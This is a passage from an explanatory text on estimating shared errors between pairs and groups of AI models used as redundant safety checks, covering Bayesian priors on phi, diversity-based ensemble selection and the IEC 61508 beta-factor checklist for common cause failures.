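The distance can still help set a starting estimate of a pair's phi, which graded outcomes then correct. That estimate is based mostly on the average phi of comparable pairs, and the distance adjusts it slightly. With the figures above, the starting estimate is 0.415 for a pair one standard deviation closer than average and 0.367 for a pair one standard deviation further apart.

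The Dirichlet update used for two-channel safety systems requires converting each starting value into a set of imagined items. If each model is expected to err on 20% of items, a phi of 0.367 implies joint errors on 9.9% of items, and a phi of 0.415 implies 10.6%. With a prior worth 20 imagined items, the distant pair starts with 1.97 imagined joint errors and the close pair with 2.13.

Now suppose that, as in the earlier example, 100 graded items give 4 joint errors, 14 errors by the first model alone, 16 by the second alone and 66 items without errors. The table shows phi after the update for two strengths of prior. The larger one, 88 imagined items, corresponds to the standard deviation of 0.12 for a new task:

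| Imagined items | Close pair | Distant pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 88 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The choice of prior strength changes the estimate by more than a tenth, while the distance changes it by one or two hundredths. An assessor should therefore put more effort into deciding how far to trust experience with other pairs of models than into measuring the distance precisely. If those pairs involved other tasks or older models, a prior worth 88 imagined items would be too strong.

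The distance can be combined with published disagreement rates or other measures of similarity, but distances calculated from the same answers, such as the compression score and semantic distance, contain some of the same information. Treating each one as new evidence would make the prior look far stronger than it is.

### Choosing among half a million ensembles

A weak predictor is more useful when there are many candidates and only the average result matters. Suppose a team has two pairs of models of similar accuracy and picks the pair whose answers are further apart. With a correlation of −0.216 and roughly normal distributions, that pair will have fewer shared errors about 57% of the time, slightly better than chance.

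Tieman and Markou had far more to choose from, because 38 models can form 501,942 different groups of five. They gave each group a diversity score based on the compression scores of its members and selected the 200 highest. They compared these groups with others whose members had similar accuracy. Under majority vote, with an answer counting only if at least three members gave it, the results per 100 questions were:

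| | Selected groups | Comparable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.1 | 15.7 |

The selected groups gave 1.26 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions (interval 0.35 to 2.17), or about a tenth fewer. They gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. Groups selected by semantic distance also gave fewer wrong answers, but only 0.26 to 0.48 fewer per 100.

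Such a weak relation can produce a visible gain because the selected groups are extreme. Across all groups, diversity had a correlation of −0.209 with wrong majority answers when the members' accuracy was held fixed. If both followed normal distributions, the 200 most diverse groups would average about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean in diversity. Their expected number of wrong answers would then be about 0.75 standard deviations below the mean (0.209 × 3.6). Even so, about a fifth of them would do worse than the average group. Diversity is therefore a reasonable predictor of the selected groups' average result, but an unreliable one for any single group, let alone for one of the ten pairs inside it.

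The gain is also less firmly established than the number of groups suggests, because the groups share models. Two hundred groups of five were drawn from only 38 models, so the average model appears in 26 of them. The interval is based on differences between benchmarks, so it does not show how the method would work with other models. Tieman and Markou also counted how often all five members of a group gave the same wrong answer when all were wrong. This happened less often in the selected groups on average, but the interval for the difference included zero.

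Requiring four matching answers instead of three removed the advantage. The selected groups then answered fewer questions and, when they did answer, were right about as often as the comparable groups.

A team with some graded items gains far more by finding the most accurate model than by selecting a group of models. When a group's answer was its most common one, even without a majority, the selected groups were right on 78.1% of questions and the comparable groups on 76.8%. The best single member of a selected group, chosen on one half of the questions and tested on the other, was right on 84.7%. Accuracy also mattered more than diversity in the results for labelled diversity scores.

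### A checklist for shared hardware failures

Safety engineers have long used a different proxy to estimate shared failures before observing any. An annex to part 6 of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives a method for quantifying the effect of hardware-related common cause failures (IEC, 2010). The method derives a beta factor, β, from a description of the design. β is the share of one channel's failures that also affect all the other channels. For two similar channels that seldom fail, β is almost the same as phi.

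The checklist has 37 questions about matters such as the separation of cables, the training of staff and the testing of equipment. In the 1997 draft, IEC (1997), using different electrical technologies in two logic channels earns 7 points and thorough environmental testing earns 20. Having designers who did not communicate with one another earns only 2. A table converts the total into β:

| Total score | β for logic systems | β for sensors and actuators |
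|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

IEC acknowledges in the draft that it knew of no data for calibrating the method and that the values rest on engineering judgement. The checklist's output, a share of failures, looks more precise than the compression score but has less evidence behind it, because the score's relation with shared errors has been measured.

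Another problem is that the table assigns β in steps, so raising a score from 46 to 69 changes nothing, while raising it from 44 to 46 cuts β by half or more. One of the draft's worked examples has a score of 44.5 and lists a β of 2% for undetected failures and 5% for detected ones, although the table gives 5% for both. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, also criticise the unexplained scores and the high credit for diversity, which some industries avoid because it makes maintenance more complicated and mistakes more likely.

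Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, wanted to add 33 questions but could not fit them into the existing scoring, because the standard does not explain how it assigns points. Their own method limits β to 10% for a company with a strong safety culture, 20% for a moderate one and 30% for a poor one. A longer checklist may help engineers find weaknesses, but these limits are also a matter of judgement.

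The value of β can decide whether a system appears safe enough. For two channels, either of which can act alone, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability of failure when the system is needed as approximately

[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

where λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures in one channel and τ is the time between tests. Suppose that λτ is 0.02. With β = 5%, the system fails about 6 times in 10,000 demands, and with β = 12%, about 13 times. Common failures account for most of the total in both cases.

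Field data suggest that the assumed values are often too low. Engineers and plant staff reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations for *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015). The resulting values of β were 11–20%, depending on equipment type, whereas a 2013 industry handbook had given 5–7%. All the new values exceed the checklist's 10% maximum for sensors and actuators. Part of the difference may come from the definition, since Hauge and colleagues also counted shared failures of similar components that did not back each other up.

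They kept using checklists, but wrote new ones for each type of equipment and used them to adjust the field-data average for local conditions. The compression score could similarly be used to adjust an estimate that starts from the average phi of graded pairs.

Averages from the field are uncertain too. Some installations had no common failures for a given type of equipment, and others had a great many. Among 346 level transmitters, which measure how full a tank is, 54 failed without being detected automatically, and 13 of those failures occurred in three common events. Depending on the formula, this gives a β of 13%, 18% or 24%. The largest event involved nine transmitters. Without it, the simplest formula (failures in common events divided by all failures) would give 9% instead of 24%.
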